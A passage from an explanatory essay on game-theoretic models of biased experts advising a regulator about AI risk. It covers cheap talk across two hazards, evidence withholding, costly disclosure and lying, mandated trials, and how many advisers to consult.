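where b·e means multiplying the two pairs entry by entry and adding the results. He can gain from an error only through the middle term. For expert 1 and an error of (0.1, −0.1), that term is 1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0, and it is zero for every error at right angles to his bias. If the other expert's answer allows him only errors of that kind, his loss is hers plus a constant, and he wants what she wants. The size of his bias affects only the constant, so experts with biases of (100, 100) and (100, −100) would give the same answers.

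Battaglini (1999), the conference draft of the same article, gives a method for any pair of biases. The decision maker asks each expert for the quantity that the *other* one wants to push up. Expert 2 wants to push up misuse precaution at the expense of the rest, so she asks expert 1 for the difference. Expert 1 wants to push up everything, so she asks expert 2 for the sum. The method fails only when the biases lie along the same line, as they always do on a single scale, because then the two questions are the same.

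Battaglini stresses that the directions need to differ only slightly, which is true in the model, but a slight difference would be little use to a regulator because it magnifies small errors in the experts' reports. With biases of (1, 1) and (1, 0.8), she would ask one expert for the sum, 0.8, and the other for the misuse figure plus 0.8 times the loss-of-control figure, which is 0.76. If the second expert mistakenly reports 0.77, she chooses 0.65 for misuse and 0.15 for loss of control, and is wrong by 0.05 on each. The same slip by expert 1 in the original example would have led to an error of 0.005.

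### The right question is often not the expert's subject

With these biases, asking the security specialist only about misuse and the other expert only about loss of control goes badly. Each can then move one level freely, and each wants that level one unit higher. They answer 1.6 and 1.2, exactly the levels expert 1 would choose if the decision were his, and she takes a loss of 2.

She can trust expert 2 on the total amount of precaution, although his knowledge and his business both concern misuse. She can trust expert 1 on the comparison between the hazards, but not on either hazard separately. If a specialist's only bias is towards more precaution against his own hazard, say (1, 0), she can trust him on the *other* hazard, about which he may know very little. This problem can't arise in Battaglini's model, where every expert knows everything, but it would be hard to avoid on a real panel.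 Generalists are better suited to questions about totals and comparisons.

Lobbies tend to divide the subject the other way. Battaglini uses an example from the political scientist David Austen-Smith, the 1977 House of Representatives debate on the US Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter emission rules presented a lot of evidence on health and the environment and almost ignored the economy, while their opponents argued almost entirely about jobs in the car industry. If each lobby's bias lay along its own topic, the recipe would have had the environmentalists estimate the job losses and the car makers the health benefits. But the lobbies offered data as well as opinions, so the House was not relying on cheap talk alone.

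### Speaking in turn, and secret agreements

The experts should normally answer at the same time. Suppose expert A has bias (1, 0) and expert B has bias (1, 1), so she asks A for the sum and B for the misuse figure. If A speaks first and B hears him, A can overstate the sum by 1. B's best response is to overstate the misuse figure by 1/2, which leaves both levels 1/2 too high. Compared with honest answers, A's loss falls from 1 to 0.5 and B's from 2 to 0.5. Battaglini shows that speaking in turn does no harm if the two biases are at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are, because neither expert's best answer then depends on what the other has said.

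Experts 1 and 2 could both gain by agreeing to lie, since both want more precaution against misuse. If expert 1 said 1.4 and expert 2 said 1.8, she would choose 1.6 and 0.2, and each expert's loss would fall from 2 to 1. But if expert 2 expects expert 1 to say 1.4, he does better still by telling the truth, which cuts his loss to 0.5. Expert 1 has the same temptation, so without a binding contract or a payment between them, neither would keep the agreement. Battaglini proves that this holds for any two biases that don't lie along one line, provided losses are squared.

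Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested games built on this logic in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. In the laboratory, too, people got more information from two advisers than from one.

### When news about one hazard is news about the other

Even if expert 1 is honest about the difference, asking only him about it usually fails. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) shows that what an expert says on one dimension often changes what the decision-maker believes about another.

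Suppose systems with a greater excess of misuse risk also tend to be more dangerous overall, and her best guess of the sum is 0.6 plus half the difference. If expert 1 truthfully says the difference is 0.4, she guesses a sum of 0.8, which is correct. But if he says 1.2, she raises her guess of the sum to 1.2 and chooses 1.2 and 0, which cuts his loss from 2 to 1.6. He has no direct stake in the difference, but lying about it lets him move the total, which he does care about. The larger his bias, the more he would exaggerate.

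An expert might still be believed when he says which of two hazards is worse, since that raises the decision maker's precaution against one and lowers it against the other. In *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, the working paper behind their article, Levy and Razin accept that such statements can be credible in carefully balanced cases. But they argue that when the conflict is large, a small change in the probabilities, or in the weight the expert gives each hazard, destroys the balance, and then nothing he says has any influence.

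The second expert solves this problem. Once expert 2 has told her the sum, expert 1's answer about the difference can't change her mind about it. As Levy and Razin point out, this depends on both experts knowing exactly the same things. She should give some weight to what the difference suggests if expert 2 is slightly unsure of the sum. Suppose she gives 90% weight to expert 2's figure and 10% to her own guess based on the difference. Expert 1 then gains by overstating the difference by about 0.1. If his bias were (10, 10), he would overstate it by about 1. She can't correct for this by subtracting the exaggeration, because he would then add more, as the lone expert did on a single scale. So the size of the bias does matter when the experts make errors and the hazards are linked, and both seem likely with AI risk.

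Battaglini later proved that full revelation can survive small, continuous errors, but according to Ambrus and Lu, his proof needs a state that is equally likely to lie anywhere on an unlimited range and doesn't extend to an ordinary probability distribution. They offer a different remedy for experts who are always slightly off, worked out for a single unlimited scale. The experts report to an impartial mediator, who recommends an action. If the two reports are too far apart for both to be honest, the mediator sometimes recommends something wildly wrong. Since any misreport has some chance of producing such a mismatch, both experts tell the truth, even when their errors are large. However, this requires that there be no limit on how wrong the recommendation can be, and few ministers would adopt a procedure that could deliberately recommend an absurd policy.

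### When the options are limited

In the two-hazard example, every possible pair of answers fits some state, so she never hears a contradiction and never has to decide who lied. This is a major advantage over the checking rules for a single scale, but it depends on neither level having limits.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate the difficulty with a government budget. A policymaker divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, and neither has a stake in healthcare. If spending could be negative, the policymaker would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and give healthcare the rest. But suppose the correct shares are 60% for education, 30% for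 the military and 10% for healthcare. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 30% for the military, and the right-wing analyst reports 80% for education. These add up to 110% of the budget, and the policymaker can't tell which analyst is wrong.

She now needs a response that would make both of them regret lying. Here she can spend everything on healthcare, the worst budget for both analysts. Ambrus and Takahashi call two biases *similar* if, as here, some possible state is the worst for both experts. They prove that when the set of states is bounded, full revelation is possible for biases of every size if and only if the biases are similar. Suppose instead that the right-wing analyst wants to pay for the military entirely out of education. His worst budget then gives everything to education, which his opponent would like best. The biases are no longer similar, and full revelation fails once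 they are large enough.

The two-hazard example fails this test if both levels must lie between 0 and 1. When no precaution is needed, the state is (0, 0), and expert 1, whose bias is (1, 1), would prefer any other action to (0, 0). So whenever expert 2 reports (0, 0) and expert 1 disagrees, the decision maker must choose (0, 0), or expert 1 would gain by lying when (0, 0) is the true state. Expert 2 can therefore bring about (0, 0) by reporting it. If the true state is (0, 0.1), it will do so, because that lowers its loss from 2 to 1.81. No rule can therefore keep both experts honest. Two experts who both want more precaution against both hazards, even in very different proportions, would pass the test, because (0, 0) is then the worst outcome for both.

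Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is possible if the biases are small enough that their lengths add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. For this square, that limit is about 0.71, and biases of (1/12, 1/12) and (1/12, −1/12) have a combined length of only 0.24. But the equilibrium depends on her jumping to a distant action when the two reports differ slightly, the same implausible threat that experts with opposed biases required on a single scale. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore consider a requirement called diagonal continuity, under which nearly equal reports must lead to nearly the same action. In the square, this requirement makes full revelation impossible if one expert wants more precaution against both hazards and the other wants less against both, however mild their biases.

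If the two experts' biases don't point in exactly opposite directions, and the probabilities meet mild conditions, there is an equilibrium with diagonal continuity in which the decision-maker does better than if she ignored the advice. This holds however large the biases are, whereas a lone expert's advice on a single scale would stop being useful if the expert's bias were large enough.

### Small disagreements, small responses

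Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study a decision-maker who has limited options and is unsure of the experts' biases. They look for rules under which a small discrepancy between the reports changes the action only slightly. They find that when the biases may be arbitrarily large, a rule of this kind achieves full revelation whenever any rule does, apart from an unusual case in which the possible biases have infinitely many extremes.

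Their min rule extends the practice of taking the lower of two figures when both experts want more precaution. In the two-hazard example, she asks both experts for both levels, works out each expert's sum and difference, and acts on the lower sum and the lower difference. If one reports (0.6, 0.2) and the other (0.6, 0.3), the sums are 0.8 and 0.9 and the differences 0.4 and 0.3, so she chooses 0.55 and 0.25. Expert 1 can't raise the sum by exaggerating, and expert 2 can't raise the difference.

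The rule breaks down only where the action it calls for is impossible. Suppose misuse precaution can't fall below zero and the reports are (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.3). The lower sum is 0.2 and the lower difference is −0.3, which would require a misuse level of −0.05. Both experts want more precaution against misuse, so punishing them always means choosing less of it, which is impossible at zero. In this example, she can still learn everything if there is a ceiling on misuse precaution and both a floor and a ceiling on precaution against the other hazard. Meyer and colleagues give a general test that she needs to apply only along the edges of the set of possible actions. At any smooth point on an edge, full revelation fails if the direction pointing straight inwards lies strictly between the two biases. They prove that if small lies can be deterred along the edges, large ones can be deterred everywhere.

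Meyer and colleagues assume that nobody anticipates mistakes, so small responses do not show that the min rule works when mistakes are expected. Once the decision-maker expects them, the min rule has the same weakness as taking the lower figure on a single scale.

### What she must know about the experts

Battaglini's method doesn't require her to know how strongly an expert is biased, or the experts to know each other's exact preferences. But everyone must know the *direction* of each bias, and a mistake about the direction makes the size matter too. In the following table, she wrongly believes that expert 1's bias is (1, 1), while expert 2 answers honestly. The right levels are 0.6 and 0.2 throughout.

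| Expert 1's true bias | Difference he reports | Her action |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.60 and 0.20 |
| (10, 10) | 0.4 | 0.60 and 0.20 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.15 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.85 and −0.05 |
| (10, 9) | 1.4 | 1.10 and −0.30 |

He overstates the difference by the gap between the two parts of his bias. The third and fifth rows show the same misjudgement of direction, and the damage is ten times as great when the bias is ten times as large. So misjudging direction does the most harm with strongly biased experts, although Battaglini's theorem seems to make such experts harmless.

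She also needs to know how much the expert minds an error on each hazard. If expert 1 has bias (1, 1) but counts errors on misuse twice as heavily, he will overstate the difference by two thirds. To allow for this, Battaglini defines the direction by how the expert's satisfaction changes as she moves away from her own ideal, not just by what he would like best. She may learn from a declaration of interests who pays an expert, but she will rarely learn from it how he would trade one hazard against another.

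Meyer and colleagues require the decision-maker to know much less. With two hazards, she needs to know only the range of directions in which the experts might lean, and she applies the min rule to the two directions in that range that are furthest apart. If she is sure only that both experts want at least as much precaution as she does against each hazard, those directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so she asks both experts about both hazards and takes the lower figure for each. This works with levels limited to between 0 and 1, and for any mixture of motives within the range of possible directions.

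For this to work, she must be certain of the range. If an expert who seems to want more precaution might secretly want less, any response that would punish him if he wants more would reward him if he wants less, so no rule can guarantee that he tells the truth.

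## What if experts can withhold evidence but cannot invent it?

So far the experts could say anything, because nobody could check their figures. Much of the evidence on AI risk, such as test logs, is harder to fake, but a developer can still withhold test results. Economists study such cases as persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that his model costs less to run than some competing models. The chart may be accurate, but a careful buyer will wonder whether the models left off it are cheaper to run.

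### Why silence gives the expert away

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, argue that a decision-maker may need no second expert if she is sceptical and knows both what the expert wants and what he has evidence about. Suppose again that the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a developer's expert wants as little precaution as possible in every state. An expert this extreme would reveal nothing by cheap talk, but he now has proof of the exact state, which he can show or withhold.

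Suppose an expert wants the decision maker to choose a low number, and she would choose 1/2 if he showed her nothing. He would then show her every state below 1/2 and hide the rest, so she should infer from his silence that the state lies between 1/2 and 1, and choose 3/4. But if she responds to silence with 3/4, he does better to show every state below 3/4, and she should then respond to silence with 7/8. This continues until she responds to silence with 1. An expert who knows that the state is 0.9 then shows his proof, because she would otherwise assume that the state is higher. She learns every state, and her expected loss is zero.

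If she takes silence at face value and always responds to it with 1/2, she never learns about states above 1/2, and her loss is 0.042. An opposed expert with the same proof would prevent this loss. He wants as much precaution as possible, so he shows every state above 1/2, the developer's expert shows every state below it, and she learns everything without inferring anything from silence. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can replace scepticism when the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that it is not enough in general for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker. Scepticism can't be taken for granted, since Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many people in a laboratory game were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they had repeated feedback.

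### When the expert may have nothing to show

The argument also fails if the expert may have no evidence. He can then hide bad news by claiming he never ran the test, and the person he advises can't tell whether that is true.

Suppose the developer's expert has proof half the time. Let d be her action after silence. He shows every state below d that he can prove and hides every state above it. States above d therefore always lead to silence, and states below it lead to silence half the time. The average state after silence equals d when

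½ d² = (1 − d)², so that d = 0.586.

Her expected loss is 0.057. With an honest expert who had proof equally often, it would be 0.042, so withholding adds 0.015. If the developer's expert had proof nine times in ten, she would respond to silence with 0.76 and her loss would fall to 0.019. This is a good reason for a regulator to keep a register of the tests that developers start. If she knows a test took place, a missing result counts against the developer almost as much as a bad one.

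### Two experts on the same side

Experts who want opposite outcomes would each show evidence that the other hides. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) shows that a second expert who wants the opposite outcome is the most helpful choice only if the two tend to have evidence, or lack it, at the same time. In the model, each expert wants either no precaution or the maximum, whatever the state, and has either proof of the exact state or no evidence.

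Suppose each expert has proof half the time. If the experts are opposed, she chooses 1/2 when both are silent. The developer's expert reveals states below 1/2 when he has proof, and the cautious expert does the same for states above 1/2. Only one expert is willing to reveal any given state, and he has proof half the time, so her loss is 1/24 (about 0.042), half of what it would be without advice.

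Now suppose both are developer's experts, and whether one has proof tells her nothing about whether the other does. She responds to silence with 2/3. Either expert will show a state below 2/3, so she learns it unless both lack proof, which happens one time in four. She never learns a state above 2/3, but her action is then wrong by at most 1/3. The loss is

¼ × (2/3)³/3 + (1/3)³/3 = 1/27, or 0.037,

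which is lower than with the opposed pair. The second developer's expert covers for the first when he has nothing, and he also makes silence more suspicious, which forces both of them to reveal more.

Both advantages shrink when the two experts lack evidence at the same time. The opposed pair's loss doesn't change, because she relies on only one of them in any state.

| How the experts' evidence is related | Chance that neither has proof | Loss, two like-minded experts | Loss, two opposed experts |
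|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one always has proof | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| Break-even | 0.30 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Both test the same system, which is sometimes untestable | 0.375 | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Both have proof or neither does | 0.50 | 0.057 | 0.042 |

In the fourth row, the developer gives usable access two times in three, and when it does, each expert's test succeeds three times in four. The argument from silence works again in the first row, where exactly one of two like-minded experts always has the proof, so if neither presents it, one of them must be hiding it.

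If a regulator's advisers all depend on the same developer for access, or all read the same evaluation, she should choose advisers with opposing interests. If they run separate tests by different methods, two advisers with the same interests may serve her better. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that rules requiring panel members to share their documents tend to give experts the same evidence, which strengthens the case for a panel with opposing interests. They admit that diversity of interests and diversity of evidence are hard to separate in practice. Two industry lobbyists probably know the same people, so replacing one with an activist changes the panel's sources as well as its interests.

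The advantage of like-minded experts also depends on how much she minds large errors. With independent evidence, Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that a like-minded pair is best if the probabilities have no sharp peak or heavy tails (their density is log-concave) and her loss does not accelerate too fast as errors grow. Squared loss satisfies the second condition. They also try a harsher loss, which makes an error of 0.5 about thirteen times as bad as an error of 0.25, instead of four times. The opposed pair then does slightly better, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.07. It also does better if the state is very likely to lie near the middle, because a like-minded pair then hides many of the most likely states.

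On AI risk the harsh loss may be the realistic one, at least for errors in one direction. With two developer's experts, the worst case of too little precaution is that she chooses 2/3 when 1 is right. With two cautious experts, she responds to silence with 1/3, and may do so when 1 is right. If she fears too little precaution, the two developer's experts are the safer like-minded pair, because they carry the burden of proof.

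### When showing or hiding evidence has a price

In these examples an expert loses nothing by showing or hiding his evidence. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) assume that he loses something by doing one or the other. Disclosure may require lawyers or give away trade secrets. Concealment may bring a fine or disgrace if someone discovers it; Kartik and colleagues mention that US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Each expert in their model has his own inconclusive evidence and wants the decision-maker's belief to be either as high or as low as possible.

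Consider a developer who wants a regulator to believe that its system is safe. Its own evidence puts the chance of safety at 60%, and if it says nothing she will put the chance at 50%. Suppose disclosing the evidence costs the developer as much as a ten-point increase in her estimate is worth to it, so it is indifferent between disclosing and keeping quiet. Now add a second expert. The developer thinks 60% is right, so it expects the second expert's evidence to move her estimate toward 60%, say from 50% to 55% on average. Disclosure would then raise her estimate by only five points on average, which is worth less than it costs, so the developer keeps quiet.

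The effect reverses when there is a penalty for hiding evidence. If the penalty is equivalent to ten points, a developer advising her alone is indifferent when its evidence puts the chance at 40% and silence would leave her at 50%. If there is a second expert, the developer expects that expert to pull her belief down towards 40%, so it gains less from hiding its evidence and discloses it.

This effect does not depend on the direction of the second expert's bias. When concealment is costly, the regulator always gains from more experts. When disclosure is costly, an extra expert can leave her worse off on balance, even if his bias opposes the first expert's. Lowering the cost of disclosure for every expert can also hurt her, since each then expects the others to disclose more. When neither concealment nor disclosure is costly, every expert behaves exactly as he would alone. This does not hold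 for the like-minded experts in the model of Bhattacharya and colleagues, who would both hold proof of the same fact. Two laboratories that test an AI system in different ways, and get different imperfect results, are closer to the model of Kartik and colleagues.

AI developers may withhold evidence of danger because disclosing it can spur their rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may bring forward its next research investment. More advanced laboratories lose more from being chased, so they withhold warnings more often. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside the public one can greatly reduce the chance that a given warning prompts a rival to speed up. Voluntary warnings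 still lower the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reason to give them is to prevent a shared accident. The work of Kartik and colleagues suggests that a regulator in this situation should first penalize concealment and only then add experts to the panel.

### When evidence can be bent

Some evidence can be faked, but only with effort or risk. A developer can choose flattering test settings or prompt its system badly when looking for dangerous skills, but doing so takes work and could damage its reputation. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed experts who both know the true state and face a larger penalty the further their reports stray from it. They advise a decision-maker who has only two options.

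Suppose the decision-maker can license a system or refuse it, and the state is the net benefit of a licence, so she wants to license when it is above zero. One expert wants a licence even when the benefit is as low as −0.3, and the other opposes it until the benefit reaches 0.3. Each expert's stake in the decision is proportional to the distance between the net benefit and his own cut-off, and a false report lowers his payoff by the square of the lie's size. If one report is positive and the other negative, she follows the more extreme one, which is her equilibrium rule in Vaccari's model when the two experts are mirror images.

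Suppose the true benefit is −0.1. If the opponent reports it truthfully, the supporter can report 0.11 and win the licence. The lie lowers his payoff by 0.044, but the licence raises it by 0.2. The opponent would then do better to report −0.12, which barely lowers his own payoff. The supporter could raise his figure again, but a report above 0.347 would lose him more than the licence is worth, and the opponent can counter any report up to that. So the supporter tells the truth, the opponent no longer needs to exaggerate, and the cycle begins again. Because no fixed pair of reports is stable, each expert sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates unpredictably, and the decision-maker sometimes decides wrongly.

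The experts lie only in close cases, when the benefit is between −0.18 and 0.18. Outside that range, an expert would lose more than he gained from a lie big enough to reverse her decision, so both tell the truth. Vaccari also finds that large lies are more common than small ones when the cost of lying accelerates with the size of the lie, as it does here. In some equilibria she always decides correctly, but Vaccari rejects them because they require her to believe, after an unexpected report, that an expert has deliberately damaged his own case.

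Letting the experts speak in turn would help. Suppose the supporter in the example goes first. When the true benefit is −0.1, he knows that the opponent would counter any lie worth telling with a larger one, so he doesn't lie. When it is 0.1, he reports 0.347, just high enough that the opponent would lose by contradicting him. The decision maker chooses correctly in both cases, although the supporter has to exaggerate to defend a true claim. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* finds more generally that consulting opposed experts in turn and in public is the only simple arrangement that is both efficient and proof against collusion.

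Courts face a similar choice between hearing two parties and appointing one investigator. Under an earlier theorem by Hyun Song Shin, hearing both parties is always better for the court when evidence is fully verifiable. The first version of Vaccari's *Competition in Signaling* (2021) shows that appointing one investigator can be better when evidence is not fully verifiable.

### Who will go and look?

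In these models, the experts already have their evidence. On AI risk, somebody has to design, pay for and run the tests that produce it, and an expert who doesn't expect to gain from the results may not bother.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why employing two partisans can be better than employing one neutral investigator. Suppose a regulator can tighten the rules, relax them or leave them alone. An adviser can search for evidence that favours tightening and for evidence that favours relaxing. Each search costs him 1 and succeeds half the time. The regulator changes the rules only if all the evidence favours the same change. She can't observe the adviser's effort, so she can reward him only according to her decision.

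She might pay a neutral adviser whenever the rules change. He is paid half the time if he searches on one side, and also half the time if he searches on both, because the rules then change only when exactly one search succeeds. The second search costs him 1 and is as likely to cancel his first finding as to produce a new one, so no bonus will make him do both. If she instead hires two advocates, she can pay one of them 4 if she tightens the rules and the other 4 if she relaxes them. Each is paid when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, one time in four, so he expects to earn 1, which just covers the cost of his search. She gets both searches for an expected total of 2.

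The case for using advocates depends on advisers' rewards being tied to the decision. If the decision-maker could pay for each authenticated test result, whatever it showed, one neutral adviser would be enough. Advocates also have a strong incentive to withhold evidence that helps the other side. The case for them is therefore strongest where an adviser's career or standing depends on winning the argument, which seems true of many people who give evidence on AI.

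The difficulty of gathering evidence also affects how like-minded and opposed panels compare. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that like-minded experts can leave the work to each other, while opposed experts can't, because each reports evidence that the other hides. In their review of earlier work, Beniers and Swank (2004) recommend experts whose preferences are close to the decision-maker's when evidence is easy to gather, and opposed extremists when it is hard.

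A difference in belief alone may also make an adviser work harder to gather evidence. In Che and Kartik (2009), *Opinions as Incentives*, the adviser wants what the decision-maker wants in every state but starts with a different estimate of the state. Suppose she expects the right change in precaution to be 0, he expects it to be 0.2, and both treat their estimates as having a variance of 0.04. A test would give a reading whose noise has the same variance, so she would move halfway from 0 to the reading. If he shared her initial estimate, the test would reduce his expected loss by 0.02. Because he disagrees, it reduces his expected loss by 0.05, even if he has to disclose every result, since he thinks her estimate is wrong and expects the test to move it halfway to his.

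An adviser with a different preference but the same belief has no such motive. He expects that, on average, the evidence won't change her action, so the test is worth only 0.02 to him, the same as to a like-minded adviser.

The drawback is that he will hide some results. If she responds to silence with 0, he withholds mildly reassuring readings, between −0.4 and 0, because he would rather she stayed at 0 than moved lower. She anticipates this and responds to silence with something below 0. That gives him another reason to find evidence, because she now moves lower if he reports nothing. Che and Kartik show that if she can choose among advisers with a wide range of opinions, she should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. A slight difference of opinion leads to almost no withholding but noticeably more effort, whereas a slight difference in preference may not help at all. So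 it matters a great deal whether a critic of AI is honestly pessimistic or has something to gain. Letting the adviser make the decision would remove much of his motive to investigate, since he would no longer need to convince anyone.

### Two experts who choose the same test

An expert who gathers evidence can also choose what to look for. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), two experts with identical interests each choose a test publicly, see the result privately and then report it. In one equilibrium, both experts choose the same test and report the result truthfully because the decision maker can compare their reports, even though she cannot verify either one.

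In their example, the chance of some fact, such as a system being dangerous, starts at 45%. The test that suits the experts best moves it to 30% or 60%, each half the time. A lone expert would misreport both results. With two experts, if their reports differ, the decision maker knows that one has lied but not which. She then acts as if the chance were 40%, and both experts like that action less than the one she would take if she knew the true result, whichever result it was. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment always exists for the test that experts with identical interests like best.

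The experts benefit more from this than she does. Their reports are honest, but the experts chose the test because its results lead to decisions they like. If they chose a test that removed all uncertainty, they would not report honestly in this example, because her best actions under certainty are the ones they like least. As in the earlier cheap-talk models, honest reports that differed would also trigger the punishment.

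Two other models also suggest that scepticism gets an expert to reveal his findings but doesn't make him run the test the decision-maker would have chosen. In Escudé (2023), the expert learns in secret and can misreport only within limits. A fully sceptical decision-maker learns everything he discovered, but he decides what to discover. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the decision-maker doesn't know how many tests the expert can run, and he shows her whichever results he likes. Under general conditions, he does as well as if he could commit in advance to a test of his choice and to reporting its result honestly.

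### Requiring the test

She could choose the test herself and make the system's release depend on the result. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when this is better than letting developers decide and taxing the harm. In their model, the developer is more optimistic about the harm than society is, and the regulator can't observe by how much.

A tax on harm fails because the regulator doesn't know what the developer privately believes about the risk. Suppose releasing a system would earn the developer 1 and might cause harm of 10. Society puts the chance of harm at 20%, for an expected harm of 2, but the developer puts it at 1%. If the regulator charges him for any harm that occurs, he expects to pay 0.1 and releases the system. She would have to charge twenty times the harm to make him expect to pay 2, and she can't calculate that multiple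 without knowing his estimate.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator either allow the release at once or first require a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, she approves a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. She doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because she bases her decision on society's estimate of the harm, updated with the trial's results. In the model, this achieves the best outcome available to society. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Anthropic made that decision itself, whereas in the model the regulator decides.

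The harm a trial does to others grows in proportion to its number of users, while the chance of learning something from it grows quickly at first and then more slowly. In one version of the formula, the chance of getting an answer is the square root of the ratio of the trial's size to the size that would make an answer certain. A trial a quarter of that size has a 50% chance of giving an answer, and a trial one hundredth of that size has a 10% chance.

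The rule takes away the developer's option of not testing, and with it his best excuse for silence. But in the model, everyone sees the result of the trial. If the developer runs the trial and reports the result himself, he can again withhold evidence, so the regulator needs access to the logs as well as the power to order the test. She also has to be able to undo the release, which she can't do once a developer has published an AI model's weights.

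## Who should sit on the panel, and how many?

In the cheap-talk models so far, every expert knew the state exactly, so an extra expert was useful only as a check on the others. On a real panel, each member knows part of the truth, and a new member may bring information that nobody else has, which is a reason to make the panel large. However, the more reports a decision-maker hears, the less each one affects her decision, so each expert risks less by slanting a report.

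### One report among several

Suppose each person runs one test of an AI system, and the chance that the test finds a problem equals the state, the right level of precaution. If the decision-maker learns that r of k tests found a problem, her best action is (r + 1)/(k + 2). With two tests, she chooses 1/4 if neither found a problem and 1/2 if one did.

Each extra report of a problem therefore raises her action by 1/(k + 2). An expert who wants more precaution than she does can get that increase by lying when his test was clean. He gains if the increase is less than twice his bias, because her action then ends up closer to his ideal than if he had told the truth. If the increase is larger, she overshoots his ideal by so much that he does better to be honest. So everyone can be honest only if no expert's bias exceeds 1/(2(k + 2)), and her expected loss is then 1/(6(k + 2)). *The Choice of Political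 Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) takes this rule from earlier work by Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani. The table applies it to a decision-maker who has also run her own test.

| Honest experts | Largest bias at which all stay honest | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

If every available expert has a bias of 1/12 (about 0.083), she can rely on three of them. Adding a fourth lowers the limit on bias to 0.071, so the four can't all be honest. She can still rely on three if everyone understands that she will ignore the fourth, but then the fourth adds nothing. The direction of the biases doesn't matter here, so a fourth member from industry has the same effect as one from a campaign group with a bias of the same size.

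The decision-maker's own test also counts towards k. An expert with a bias of 0.15 would be honest with her if she had no test, because the limit would be 1/6. Once she runs one, the limit falls to 1/8 and he stops being informative, so she still has only one usable result.

*Interested Experts and Policy Advice* (Austen-Smith 1993) studies two experts of this kind, specialist committees advising a legislature that has no information of its own. Both committees can be honest if neither has a bias above 1/8, whether they report together or in turn, because a report always moves the legislature's choice by 1/4. Two opposed committees with biases of 0.15 would therefore not both be honest. Two perfectly informed experts with those biases could reveal the state exactly in a debate with rebuttal, but the threat that keeps them honest isn't available here. Two honest tests give different results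 one time in three, and the only sensible response is then to choose 1/2.

### Alignment or competence

Migrow and colleagues ask which advisers a decision-maker should choose when those whose aims are closest to hers know less. She has her own test result and can consult an aligned expert, an informed expert, or both. The aligned expert has a small bias but sometimes misreads his test. The informed expert's test is as good as hers, but he has a larger bias.

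If the aligned expert has a bias of 0.05 and reads his test correctly nine times in ten, the decision maker's best choice depends on the informed expert's bias.

| Informed expert's bias | Whom she should consult | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.110 | both | 0.037 |
| 0.110 to 0.125 | only the informed expert | 0.042 |
| above 0.125 | only the aligned expert | 0.047 |

When the informed expert's bias rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the decision maker should drop the other expert, even though nothing about that expert has changed. Suppose all three tests were clean. If she consults both experts and both are honest, she chooses 0.207. An informed expert with a bias of 0.12 would prefer 0.327, and falsely reporting a problem would move her choice to 0.42, which is closer to his ideal. If he is her only adviser, honesty leads her to choose 0.25, and he would prefer 0.37. Lying would move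 her choice to 0.50, which is slightly further from 0.37 than 0.25 is, so he tells the truth.

In general, an expert is honest if his bias is no more than half the average distance a lie would move the decision-maker's choice. This average weights each possible distance by its probability times its size. Adding another honest adviser shortens the distance, and a better-informed adviser shortens it more. If the informed expert's bias is above 0.125, he would lie even as the only adviser, so the decision-maker goes back to the aligned expert.

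This advice is hard to follow because, once the informed expert has spoken, the decision maker would gain by asking the aligned expert too. If the informed expert foresees that, he stops being honest. She therefore has to commit to leaving out the aligned expert, and the informed expert has to see that commitment. Experts who care about their reputation may behave differently, since she can check their reports against another expert's.

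The same reversals occur when the aligned expert reads his test correctly but sometimes has the same test that the decision-maker ran. They also occur when findings vary continuously. In that version, with the aligned expert's bias again at 0.05, she consults both experts until the informed expert's bias reaches about 0.113, and then the informed expert alone until it reaches about 0.12. Beyond that she drops him because his reports, though still somewhat informative, are too vague.

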